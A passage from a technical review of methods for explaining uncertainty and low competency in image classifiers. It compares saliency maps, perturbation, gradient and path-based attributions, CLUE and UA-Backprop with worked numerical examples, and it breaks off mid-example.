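In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) also ask which classes are involved, but not which image regions. They use Bayesian networks, which have a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. They run the same image through the network many times with different weights, and disagreement between the runs indicates epistemic uncertainty. The usual measure of this disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

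Mutual information is a single number, so it can't show whether the disagreement concerns two harmless classes or a harmless class and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens split it into one number per class:

Uₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ)

Here μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance of class k's probability over the runs. Summing Uₖ over all classes gives approximately the mutual information. The split is possible because a second-order approximation of entropy has no terms that mix two classes.

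Dividing by the mean matters most for rare classes, whose probabilities are too small to vary much in absolute terms. Suppose one class has a mean probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The variance of the first is about six times larger, but its U is 0.010 and the second's is 0.016, so the rarer class contributes more to the uncertainty.

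Toure and Stephens tested this on nearly 40,000 retinal photographs, graded for diabetic eye disease from 0 (healthy) to 3 (most severe). The network mistook some grade 3 eyes for healthy ones and labelled others grade 2. Mutual information was almost the same for both errors, at 0.024 and 0.027, but the class contributions were quite different. Uncertainty was concentrated on grade 2 when the network called the eye healthy, and was raised for the healthy grade when it predicted grade 2.

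The numbers can also help decide which images to send to a doctor. When the system deferred the 20% of images with the highest uncertainty about a serious grade, the network classed 30.2% of the remaining serious cases as safe, compared with 33.9% when it deferred by mutual information. Averaged over all deferral levels, the new score was 35% better than mutual information. This advantage shrank to barely 1% when the runs came from Monte Carlo dropout instead, so the choice of score may matter less than how the runs are produced.

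Toure and Stephens find the pair of classes by looking at how the probabilities vary together. If the probability of grade 2 falls whenever that of grade 0 rises, their covariance is strongly negative and the model is switching between them. This gives a pair like the one in an insecurity, but it doesn't show which part of the retina is ambiguous.

Both approaches can name only classes from the training set. In another test, Toure and Stephens gave handwritten Japanese characters to a network trained on pictures of clothing and accessories. Its uncertainty about "bag" was on average 19 times higher than on ordinary test images. The increase is a good sign that something is wrong, but the label "bag" poorly describes an image of a handwritten character.

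### Ten prediction explanations tested on unfamiliar regions

Pohland and Tomlin tested whether existing methods for explaining predictions could also find unfamiliar regions. They ran ten methods on the lunar, speed limit and park images and compared the resulting maps with hand-drawn labels.

Many of the ten are class activation maps. A convolutional network computes feature maps, coarse grids that show where it detects particular patterns. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. LayerCAM uses a separate gradient at each location. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score changes when that map is removed. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient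 of the class score along a path from a reference image, often blank, to the real image.

Each cell of the table gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate, in percent. A method that flagged pixels at random would have equal rates. The last row shows competency gradients, one of Pohland and Tomlin's own methods, for comparison.

| Method | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
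| Grad-CAM | 33 / 29 | 37 / 29 | 33 / 26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 31 / 16 | 17 / 15 | 13 / 22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36 / 34 | 19 / 48 | 26 / 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21 / 21 | 49 / 49 | 13 / 32 |
| SmoothGrad | 18 / 14 | 50 / 50 | 22 / 41 |
| DeepLIFT | 24 / 19 | 48 / 47 | 19 / 43 |
| Score-CAM | 39 / 33 | no result | 22 / 57 |
| Ablation-CAM | 35 / 33 | 26 / 47 | 21 / 45 |
| Eigen-CAM | 36 / 22 | 62 / 28 | 17 / 52 |
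| LayerCAM | 20 / 18 | 54 / 11 | 15 / 37 |
| Competency gradients | 51 / 12 | 61 / 15 | 81 / 30 |

On the lunar images, no prediction explanation finds more than 39% of the unfamiliar pixels. Two of Pohland and Tomlin's five competency methods find even fewer, 30% and 33%, but they flag only about 7% of the familiar pixels, while most of the prediction explanations flag familiar pixels nearly as often as unfamiliar ones. Guided Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM do somewhat better than chance, but still much worse than competency gradients.

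In the park results, nine of the ten methods flag a larger share of the familiar pixels than of the unfamiliar ones, as we would expect if the evidence for the label comes mostly from familiar trees and grass. These maps may explain the prediction well. A map that correctly marked the crater rim in the lunar example would also fail this test, because the rim is familiar.

Explaining competency doesn't guarantee a better map, though, since three of the five competency methods also do worse than chance in the park. The quality of the map depends on both what a method explains and how it measures each region's effect.

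Pohland and Tomlin conclude that prediction explanations are not suited to making competency maps. The results on the speed limit signs fit this conclusion less well. LayerCAM's overall accuracy there is 87.59%, higher than the 83.98% of competency gradients. Accuracy is a poor guide when the unfamiliar digit is so small, but the two methods are also close on the other measures. LayerCAM finds fewer of the digit's pixels (54% against 61%) and raises fewer false alarms (11% against 15%).

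Eigen-CAM finds 62.17% of the digit's pixels, more than any of the five competency methods, but it also flags 28% of the familiar ones. This is weaker evidence against the conclusion than it seems, because Eigen-CAM does not really explain a prediction. *Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) describes the method as taking the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's output, roughly the pattern that accounts for the most variation. It uses no class score, and *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that the map does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. In two examples from Muhammad and Yeasin, the maps stayed almost identical after they added noise designed to fool the classifier. A map that doesn't change when the label does can't explain the label, and there is little reason to expect it to explain the confidence.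 Eigen-CAM's success on the signs suggests that digits produce strong features in the network.

LayerCAM does use the class score, so its result is a real exception, and the only clear one. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT are no better than chance on the signs, Guided Grad-CAM is only slightly better, and Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM are much worse. The rates in the table also depend on where each map was cut off, so a different threshold might change some comparisons. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller and Chiaburu, 2026) compared ways of attributing uncertainty on eight metrics and concluded that no single metric was enough to judge them.

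### Why both kinds of map mark the digit

Speed limit signs differ only in their numbers, nearly all of which end in 0, so the network has to use the first digit to tell 30 from 50 or 80. If it mistakes the 2 on a 20 km/h sign for a 3, its score for "30" should depend heavily on that digit. A prediction explanation that works properly will therefore mark the 2, even though it cannot detect that the digit is new.

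The competency score also depends on the 2, because the class probability is one of its factors. The in-distribution probability probably does too. Pohland and Tomlin calculated it here from distances between feature vectors, and a network trained to read speed limits likely encodes little besides the numbers. Both terms of the competency gradient would then highlight the same few pixels. In the astronaut image, by contrast, the evidence for the label and the unfamiliar content are in different places.

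The test on signs may even favour the prediction explanation. It penalises competency gradients for often highlighting the 0. That digit does little to separate the classes, so a prediction explanation is unlikely to highlight it. This could be why LayerCAM has fewer false alarms, though nobody seems to have checked.

If we put an unfamiliar sticker near the edge of an ordinary 50 km/h sign, the network might still classify the sign correctly but with a lower competency score. An explanation of the prediction should still mark the 5, while an explanation of the lower score should mark the sticker.

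## Finding responsible regions by changing the image or differentiating the score

We can test whether a sticker lowers the competency score by altering that part of the image and seeing whether the score rises. We can also calculate, without altering the image, how quickly the score changes in response to small changes in each pixel. Pohland and Tomlin built three methods that alter the image and one that differentiates the score. Each method gives every region a dependency score, which measures how strongly the method attributes the low competency to that region. All four use the distance-based competency score of July 2024, C = p × q, where p is the class probability and q is the in-distribution probability.

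| Method | What the network receives | A region's dependency score is high if | Cost for n regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | One grid cell, cut out of the image | The crop has a low competency score | n evaluations |
| Masking | One segment, with the rest of the image covered | The masked image has a low competency score | n evaluations |
| Perturbation | The whole image, with one segment altered | The competency score rises above its original value | n + 1 evaluations |
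| Competency gradients | The original image | The score's average derivative over the segment is large | One forward and one backward pass |

The three methods that alter the image work with any competency score, because they only need its value. Competency gradients need a differentiable score, but they require no more network computation for 400 segments than for four.

Cropping is the simplest method. Pohland and Tomlin tune the height and width of the grid cells, lay the grid over the image, crop around each cell and score each crop separately. The resulting map can't be finer than the grid. If an astronaut straddles four cells, each crop contains part of her and much ordinary ground.

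### How the algorithm finds segments

The other three methods need segments that follow the outlines of objects. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, in *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, build them up from single pixels:

1. Smooth the image slightly and compute the difference in brightness between each pixel and its eight neighbours.
2. Sort the pairs of neighbours from most to least alike.
3. Start with every pixel as its own segment.
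4. Go through the pairs in order. If the two pixels are in different segments and their difference is small enough, merge the segments.

"Small enough" depends on the segments. For a segment S with |S| pixels, the limit is

Int(S) + k / |S|

and the difference must not exceed the limit of either segment. Int(S) is the largest difference the algorithm has accepted so far in building S. Rocky ground therefore tolerates larger differences than clear sky, and the algorithm doesn't break it into hundreds of pieces. The second term makes it easy for small segments to merge, and a larger k produces larger segments. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher used a k of 300 for images of 320 × 240 pixels. They segment a colour image three times, once each for red, green and blue, and keep two neighbouring pixels together only if all three results agree. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number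 of pixels.

Suppose k is 300, a stretch of ground has 3,000 pixels and an Int of 6, and an astronaut's suit has 200 pixels and an Int of 5. Their limits are 6.1 and 6.5, and the lower one applies. The two segments stay separate if the brightness changes by at least 20 everywhere along the edge of the suit. But if a single pair of pixels on a shaded boot differs by only 6, the segments merge, and no later step can separate the astronaut from the ground.

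In Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method, one weak edge is enough to join two regions, though they found that this does little harm in practice. They also prove that using the median difference along the boundary instead would make the problem NP-hard, so no known fast algorithm always solves it. Pohland and Tomlin report that competency gradients did worse on dark structures that blend into the lunar background. Merged segments could be part of the reason, since averaging over a structure and the ground around it would dilute the signal.

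Small objects can also disappear into larger segments. Felzenszwalb's code page, *Graph Based Image Segmentation*, gives example settings with a minimum segment size of 50 or 100 pixels. At either setting, a distant astronaut who covers 30 pixels can't have her own segment.

### When the alteration lowers the score

Any method that alters images may produce ones unlike anything in the training set, such as a crop or a mostly covered image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warn that changing some pixels may lower a class score simply because the network was never trained on such an image. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the explanation method.

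The problem is worse for competency, because the in-distribution probability q is meant to fall when an image looks unlike the training images. In the earlier crater rim example, painting over the astronaut with realistic ground raised q from 0.20 to 0.90. If we instead filled her outline with random noise as unfamiliar as she was, q would stay at 0.20, the competency score wouldn't rise, and perturbation would give the astronaut a low dependency score.

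Masking covers far more of the image, so the fill can easily matter more than the segment. Even with a perfect fill, a familiar region may be uninformative on its own. The red ring of a speed limit sign is the same on every sign in the training set, but it carries no information about the speed. A network given only the ring should assign a low class probability, and masking would then give this very familiar region a high dependency score. Pohland and Tomlin found that masking often reversed the expected order on the lunar images, giving low dependency scores to regions that contained unfamiliar objects. They don't explain why, but either effect could be the cause.

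Pohland and Tomlin tried blurring, adding noise, and substituting zeros, ones, average values and two kinds of random values, and kept whichever performed best. We can work out roughly where each should fail. Zeros are black, which could pass for shadow on the moon but on a sign's white disc might look like another stroke of ink. Ones are white, so they could erase a digit cleanly but would look somewhat like a spacesuit on the moon. A flat patch of average colour could pass for smooth ground but probably not for foliage. Blurring hides fine detail but leaves a white suit as a white blob. Noise removes the blob but adds a texture that no training image contained.

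All of these leave the outline of the segment visible. If the segmentation is accurate, covering an astronaut with grey leaves a grey astronaut shape, which may be nearly as unfamiliar to the model as the astronaut was. Cruder segments would hide her shape better but also cover more of the ground.

Choosing the best-performing fill also requires a measure of performance. If that measure is agreement with hand-drawn labels of unfamiliar pixels, it favours fills that find unfamiliar regions over fills that find the regions responsible for the model's incompetence. A robot in a new place has no such labels, so it cannot use them to choose a fill.

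### Two unfamiliar objects

Perturbation changes one segment at a time, so it can miss two objects that each keep the score low. In an invented example, a lunar image contains an astronaut and a ladder. The class probability is 0.95 throughout, and the in-distribution probability is a logistic function of an underlying score v:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

An empty scene has a v of 3, and each object lowers it by 6. We also assume the fill is perfect, so removing an object leaves ordinary ground.

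| Objects in the image | v | In-distribution probability | Competency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut and ladder | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Only one of them | −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| Neither | 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 |

Removing either object alone raises the score by only 0.045, which could easily be mistaken for the small changes caused by altering ordinary ground. Removing both raises it by 0.905, but someone who tested the objects only separately might conclude that neither mattered much.

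Attribution researchers call this problem saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. The gradient is also zero for both inputs, so differentiating the output doesn't help.

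A single object can cause the same problem if the segmentation algorithm splits it. If the astronaut's helmet, suit and backpack are separate segments, removing the helmet leaves the suit and backpack in place, and the image is no more familiar to the model than before. Perturbation therefore works less well both when the algorithm merges an object with its background and when it divides the object into parts.

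Masking has an advantage here because it covers everything except the region being tested, so the ladder can't keep the score low while we test the astronaut, or vice versa. If the fill were perfect, each object alone would lower the score from 0.905 to 0.045, and both would get high dependency scores.

Perturbation is also easy to repair in this example. We can measure the change in the log-odds of q, log(q / (1 − q)), which equals v, instead of the change in C. Removing either object raises v by 6, and altering familiar ground would barely change it. This requires no extra evaluations, but it works only because the effects of the two objects add up in v. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, the cap hides the effect of each input before we see the output, and no rescaling can recover it.

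### What the derivative measures

Competency gradients avoid artificial images altogether. Backpropagation gives the partial derivative of the competency score with respect to every pixel value of the original image, and the method averages these derivatives over each segment. One of the two terms in the product rule for C contains the derivative of q. When q is a logistic function of v, its slope is

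dq/dv = e^(−v) / (1 + e^(−v))² = q(1 − q)

This is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when q is 0.01, so the same small change in v changes q about 25 times less for the second image, even though that image is much less familiar. The other term is multiplied by q, so it shrinks too. The derivatives can therefore be smallest for the images that most need an explanation.

In the earlier formula for two logistic factors, the derivative is C times a weighted sum. C is the same for every pixel in an image, so it fades the whole map without changing the order of the regions. The fading causes trouble when someone applies a fixed threshold or compares maps between images. Dividing the map by C, which is the same as differentiating log C, removes this factor and has no real drawback.

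Flat parts of the functions inside the network are harder to deal with. Most image networks use ReLU functions, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x is the only reason the output isn't zero. If this happens to the features that respond to an astronaut but not to those that respond to the ground, the order of the image regions changes as well.

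Even without saturation, a derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in a pixel, while an engineer usually wants to know how much the astronaut's presence lowers the score. The derivative can be large even in a segment that didn't lower the score, such as the crater rim in the earlier example, because making the rim slightly sharper might raise the class probability.

In a later experiment, reported in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) repeatedly adjusted the pixels of low-competency images in the direction that raised the PaRCE score, with a penalty for visible changes. The score passed their threshold for 80% of the lunar images and 98% of the speed limit signs, but the changes were often barely visible and generally didn't correct the true cause of the low competency.

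The penalty partly explains why the changes were so small. Still, the score could rise to an acceptable level with the astronaut in place. The edited signs were also less realistic. A standard measure of the distance between a set of images and real ones rose from 30 to 84 after editing, even though PaRCE now rated the model competent on nearly all the edited signs. Following the gradient had apparently exploited weaknesses in the score more often than it had revealed why the model had difficulty. The result may not apply exactly to competency gradients, because Pohland and Tomlin used a different score for them and the test images here included noisy and overexposed ones.

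### The sign of the derivative

A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a negative one means that darkening it would. Pohland and Tomlin say that competency depends more on pixels with large derivatives, and that they average the derivatives over each segment. They don't mention whether they use absolute values, which makes a considerable difference.

Suppose an astronaut has 100 pixels of white suit, each with a derivative of −0.002, and 50 pixels of dark visor, each with +0.002. The signed average is about −0.0007, because the suit and visor partly cancel. The average of the absolute values is 0.002, three times the magnitude. If the map ranks segments by their signed averages, the astronaut may rank below a patch of ground with a derivative of zero. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but can't distinguish the astronaut from the crater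 rim, because almost any sensitive region has some small change that would raise the score.

To keep the sign and give it a useful meaning, we can choose a replacement x′ for the brightness x of each pixel in a segment and add up

(x′ − x) × ∂C/∂x

This estimates how much the score would change if we replaced the segment. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the suit is 0.9, the visor 0.1 and the surrounding ground 0.4. Replacing the suit with ground would raise the score by about 100 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.10, and replacing the visor would raise it by about 50 × 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.03. Both increases add to the astronaut's total. A region that supports the label would have a negative total.

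This estimates the effect of perturbing every segment with a single gradient computation, though the estimate becomes unreliable when the score curves sharply between x and x′. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the common technique of multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same kind of estimate, with black as the replacement. The total also accounts for segment size, whereas an average treats a tiny segment and a huge one alike if their pixels are equally sensitive, even though replacing the huge one would change the score much more.

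### Following the score along a path

Because Integrated Gradients averages over a whole path of images, it doesn't depend on one flat spot. If F is the output to be explained, x′ the baseline image and x the real one, the attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the two-object example, if v falls steadily from 3 to −9 along the path, the astronaut and the ladder each receive half of the 0.905 drop.

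To explain low competency, a useful baseline would have to be an image on which the model is competent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition because its class scores are near zero. But a fully black image is also unfamiliar, so its competency score should be near zero too. The attributions would then add up to the difference between two very low scores, leaving almost nothing to explain.

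An ordinary training image could serve as the baseline, but the result would then depend on which image we chose. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, that reduce this dependence by averaging over many baselines. However, most images along the path from a training image to the input would be blends of two scenes, which the network has never seen either.

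Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, whereas competency gradients needs one. Twenty steps may be too few for a score that changes abruptly. In the example with two objects, the slope of q exceeds 0.1 along only about a third of the path, so about seven of 20 evenly spaced steps would fall in the informative part. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how gradients from the flat parts of the path affect the attributions, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes computing attributions where the model makes its decision.

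Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, also compares an image with a baseline but needs only a single backward pass. It replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, so a signal can pass through a ReLU whose derivative is zero at the current input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs, because the ratios depend on how each network is built.

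An attribution map can satisfy completeness and still be wrong, since many different maps add up to the same total. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes encouraging the attributions to add up within subregions of the image as well. This would suit segments, because a planner acts on individual regions.

### Removing several segments

Shapley values account for interactions between regions by averaging each segment's effect on the score over different orders of restoring the segments to an empty scene. Perturbation corresponds to adding a segment last, when all the others are present, and masking corresponds to adding it first. In the example, adding the astronaut lowers the score by 0.860 before the ladder is added and by 0.045 afterward. Her Shapley value is the average, a drop of about 0.45, and the ladder's is the same.

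With 40 segments there are about a trillion possible combinations, so a system would have to sample random orders of the segments. Each order takes about 40 evaluations, so 100 orders take 4,000, or roughly 100 times as many as perturbation. Based on the run times Pohland and Tomlin report for perturbation, this would take about 12 seconds for a lunar image and nearly nine minutes for a speed limit sign, which is acceptable for an engineer who wants an explanation but too slow for a moving rover.

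Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that Shapley values produce artefacts, because many of the combinations look unlike anything in training. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method sometimes give different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, while the Shapley method divides it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

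Removing every pair of segments would take 780 evaluations and would find the astronaut and the ladder, but not three objects that each keep the score low. A faster search would remove the segment that raises the score most, then test removing each of the other 39 as well, taking 79 evaluations to find two objects. The first removal would raise the score by 0.045 and the second by 0.860. This search would fail in a case like Shrikumar and colleagues' capped network, where the first removal has no effect.

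### Filling the gap realistically

None of these searches is reliable if the fill itself lowers the score. One remedy is to try many plausible fills for each region and average the results, a method Shrikumar and colleagues credit to Zintgraf and colleagues. Ten fills for each of 40 segments would take 400 evaluations. Another remedy is to train a network to produce one realistic fill. Pohland and Tomlin already have two candidates for such a network, but they haven't used either to fix this problem with perturbation.

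The first is the autoencoder from their 2025 paper. It was trained only on familiar scenes, so the rebuilt image often lacks the astronaut, or has a familiar digit in place of the 2 on a 20 km/h sign. We could rebuild the image once and copy each segment's replacement from the result. Rebuilding takes about 0.005 seconds for a lunar image or 0.014 seconds for a sign, so it would add almost no time to perturbation. The whole rebuilt images reached the competency threshold in 89% of lunar cases and 75% of sign cases, so the replacement won't always be familiar enough.

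The second is the autoencoder from their reconstruction method, which fills in one blanked-out segment at a time. Its advantage is that the astronaut can't influence her own replacement, as long as the segment covers all of her. It needs a separate pass for each segment, but these passes should at most roughly double the time, because the complete reconstruction method was faster than perturbation on all three datasets.

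A learned fill can also give misleading results. Autoencoders tend to produce smooth images, which are easy to reconstruct. If we used such a fill with PaRCE, which measures familiarity by reconstruction loss, the score might rise when we replaced almost any detailed segment, including familiar foliage. We could check for this by applying the same fill to ordinary training images, which contain nothing unfamiliar to remove, and measuring how much the score rises.

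## Attributing the uncertainty of Bayesian networks and ensembles to pixels

Several groups had traced a model's uncertainty back to its input before 2024, when Pohland and Tomlin wrote that they knew of no earlier effort to explain a lack of competency. A 2017 method by Stefan Depeweg and colleagues measures how sensitive a model's uncertainty is to each input feature, averaged over a test set. In *Getting a CLUE* (2020), Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues asked which patterns in an input make a prediction uncertain.

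These groups explain a slightly different quantity, the uncertainty of an ensemble or a Bayesian network. The total uncertainty is usually the entropy of the average prediction. Its epistemic part is the mutual information from the retinal study above, and its aleatoric part is the rest. The table shows three cases for two networks that classify ground as smooth or bumpy.

| Probability of smooth ground | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
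|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first two rows, an uncertainty map and a competency map have much the same purpose, which is to show which pixels are responsible when the label may well be wrong. In the last row, if the image shows an astronaut, the competency score can still be low because the in-distribution probability is low, but there is almost no entropy to explain. Pohland and Tomlin's claim therefore holds only for competency as they define it. Most of the techniques they might have needed already existed.

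### Searching for a similar input with less uncertainty

CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, looks for a small, realistic change that would make the model certain. It needs a variational autoencoder, which can also turn new compressed vectors, called latent vectors, into realistic inputs. The search has five steps:

1. Encode the uncertain image x₀ as a latent vector z.
2. Decode z into an image x and compute the classifier's uncertainty about x.
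3. Add a penalty proportional to the total pixel difference between x and x₀.
4. Adjust z in the direction that lowers this sum, and repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 35 times.
5. Subtract x₀ from the final image. The map shows the difference at each pixel, squared but with its sign kept.

The search takes place among latent vectors because following the gradient in pixel space gives poor explanations. When Antorán and colleagues changed a handwritten digit's pixels directly to lower the entropy, the model's prediction became certain, but the image looked like the same digit with noise added. Pohland and Tomlin's pixel adjustments failed in much the same way five years later.

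CLUE can also mark features that are missing from the image. If a 9 is ambiguous because its loop is open, the map can show the stroke that would close it. An ordinary attribution method can only divide the uncertainty among features already in the image.

To test whether the changes addressed real ambiguity, Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on real data, sampled artificial data from it and trained the classifier on those samples. The generative model could then supply the true label probabilities for any altered input. They combined the uncertainty removed and the size of the change into a single score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. On artificial digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty. A method that masks pixels and fills them in with a generative model, much like perturbation with a learned fill, scored 0.38 and 0.50, and a single gradient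 step scored 0.66 and 0.68. On four tabular datasets, one of the other methods beat CLUE in five of eight comparisons.

The paper also includes a user study, which is rare in this literature. Each participant saw one case the model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. People who saw cases generated by CLUE were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for cases chosen by other people, 62% for random cases and 53% for cases made with a gradient step. The difference is large, but each group had only ten people, all of them machine learning graduate students, and the cases were rows of data about law students and criminal defendants. The study is evidence that a good counterfactual example helps people predict a model's uncertainty, but it offers little evidence about heat maps of photographs.

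One uncertain digit can have several explanations. When the search started from slightly different latent vectors, it turned the same digit into clear examples of different classes, each with its own map. *δ-CLUE* (2021) exploits this by looking for a diverse set of changes close to the original. Its sequel, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), argues that users should explain a model's uncertainty before explaining its prediction.

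The more serious weakness is the autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain digits through a small autoencoder, much of the entropy disappeared before the search began, because the autoencoder had already corrected the odd strokes. In such cases, the map highlights whatever the autoencoder can't reproduce, whether or not the classifier was uncertain about it.

### Making the contributions add up to the total

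A large change in a pixel's brightness need not have a large effect on the uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, therefore kept the idea of a similar, certain image but used it as the starting point of a path, in the manner of Integrated Gradients:

1. Find a latent vector z⁰ whose decoded image resembles the original, and which the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no entropy. This image is the reference.
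2. Find another latent vector z whose decoded image matches the original as closely as possible.
3. Move in a straight line from z⁰ to z, decoding an image at each step. A short straight path in pixel space then leads from the last decoded image to the original.
4. At each step, multiply the derivative of the entropy with respect to each pixel by the change in that pixel, and add up the products along the path.

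Over a short step, the change in entropy is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its derivative. If pixel A grows by 0.10 where its derivative is 2, and pixel B grows by 0.05 where its derivative is −1, the entropy rises by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Over the whole path, the contributions therefore add up to the entropy of the original minus that of the reference. The reference's entropy is nearly zero, so the contributions account for almost all the uncertainty in the original.

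This also solves the baseline problem with Integrated Gradients. For an image of an astronaut by a crater rim, the baseline would be an empty scene that the model confidently classifies as a crater edge, and most images along the path would resemble scenes from the training set.

Perez and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the pixels with the highest contributions first and recording the largest share of the entropy that this removed. The percentages in the column headings refer to the image's information content, which the team estimated from compressed file sizes.

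| Method | Digits, 5% | Clothing, 5% | Smiles, 10% | Bags under eyes, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through latent space | 87% | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| Straight path from a certain image | 87% | 43% | 22% | 18% |
| Straight path from a plain image | 51% | 20% | 9% | 13% |
| CLUE | 29% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| LIME | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

For small grey images, all of the improvement comes from the choice of reference. The path through latent space adds nothing there, but it does help on photographs of faces. LIME, which switches segments of the image on and off, did badly everywhere, and averaging the new method's attributions over segments also made them worse. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the images, because faces and digits don't contain separate objects that a segmentation algorithm could find. An astronaut on the moon should be an easier case, but the result is a reason not to assume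 that segments always help.

Blurring tests have no ground truth, and they favour regions that blurring happens to repair. Blurring can remove a stray stroke from a digit but not an astronaut from a landscape. The most suggestive result for our question is a single picture from a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, where ordinary Integrated Gradients, applied to the entropy, marked the leash and a human hand.

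### Weighting the class maps by uncertainty

Training a good generative model is hard for complex images, and searching it separately for each image is slow. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoided both problems with a method called UA-Backprop, which sends the uncertainty backwards through an ensemble:

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes.
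2. In each network, pass each class's share back to the raw outputs that softmax turns into probabilities. The derivatives of softmax determine the proportions, and most of a share goes to the class's own output.
3. Compute an ordinary explanation map for each raw output, and scale it so that its pixels add up to 1.
4. Multiply each map by the share its output received, add the results and average over the networks.

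If a class has probability g in one network and average probability μ across networks, its share of the epistemic uncertainty is −μ log μ minus the average of −g log g. When the networks differ only a little, this share is approximately σ²/(2μ), where σ² is the variance of g across networks. Toure and Stephens later used this approximation as their class score.

The pixels of the final map add up to the total uncertainty, but this is weak support for the method because step 3 scales every map to a sum of 1. The total would be correct even if the maps were random. The maps in step 3 also explain class scores, so no choice of weights can make an astronaut stand out if she affects none of those scores. UA-Backprop finds the evidence for the classes that the networks disagree about, so it is better suited to an ambiguous crater rim than to an unfamiliar object.

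In a blurring test on four standard image datasets, UA-Backprop removed an average of 61% of the epistemic uncertainty by blurring at most 2% or 5% of the pixels. Blur IG, a version of Integrated Gradients whose path starts from a blurred image, removed 58%, and CLUE removed 39%. With 5% of the pixels blurred, Blur IG did better than UA-Backprop on every dataset except handwritten digits. UA-Backprop's main advantage is speed. It took 0.46 seconds for a small colour photograph, compared with about 4 seconds for Blur IG and 18 for CLUE.

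Results from such tests vary a lot with how the test is set up. On handwritten digits, CLUE removed 87% of the uncertainty in Wang and colleagues' test but only 29% in Perez and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues counted pixels instead of information content, measured epistemic uncertainty instead of total entropy, and chose the strength of the blur separately for each image.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They replaced a square of 10 × 10 pixels in each test image with the same square from a training image, so that the patch didn't match its surroundings. They then found the square with the highest average attribution and measured its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one, which is the area the two squares share divided by the area they cover together.

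| Method | Average IoU | Squares with an IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.311 | 26% |
| FullGrad | 0.289 | 23% |
| CLUE | 0.192 | 11% |
| Plain gradient | 0.169 | 11% |

Two squares that share 47% of their area have an IoU of about 0.31, and placing the square at random would give an average IoU of about 0.09. The maps clearly contain information about the patch, but they locate it well in only about a quarter of the images. Even this result overstates how well the maps locate the patch in general, because Wang and colleagues used only the 200 images in each dataset whose uncertainty rose most when they inserted the patch.

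### Finding the features that networks disagree about

If we explain each network's prediction in an ensemble, the places where the explanations differ should show why the predictions differ. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, made this idea exact for ensembles whose uncertainty is measured as the variance of their outputs. They compute each feature's contribution to each network's output, then take the covariance of these contributions across the networks.

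Suppose two linear models have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the input is (3, 1). Each feature contributes its weight times its value.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
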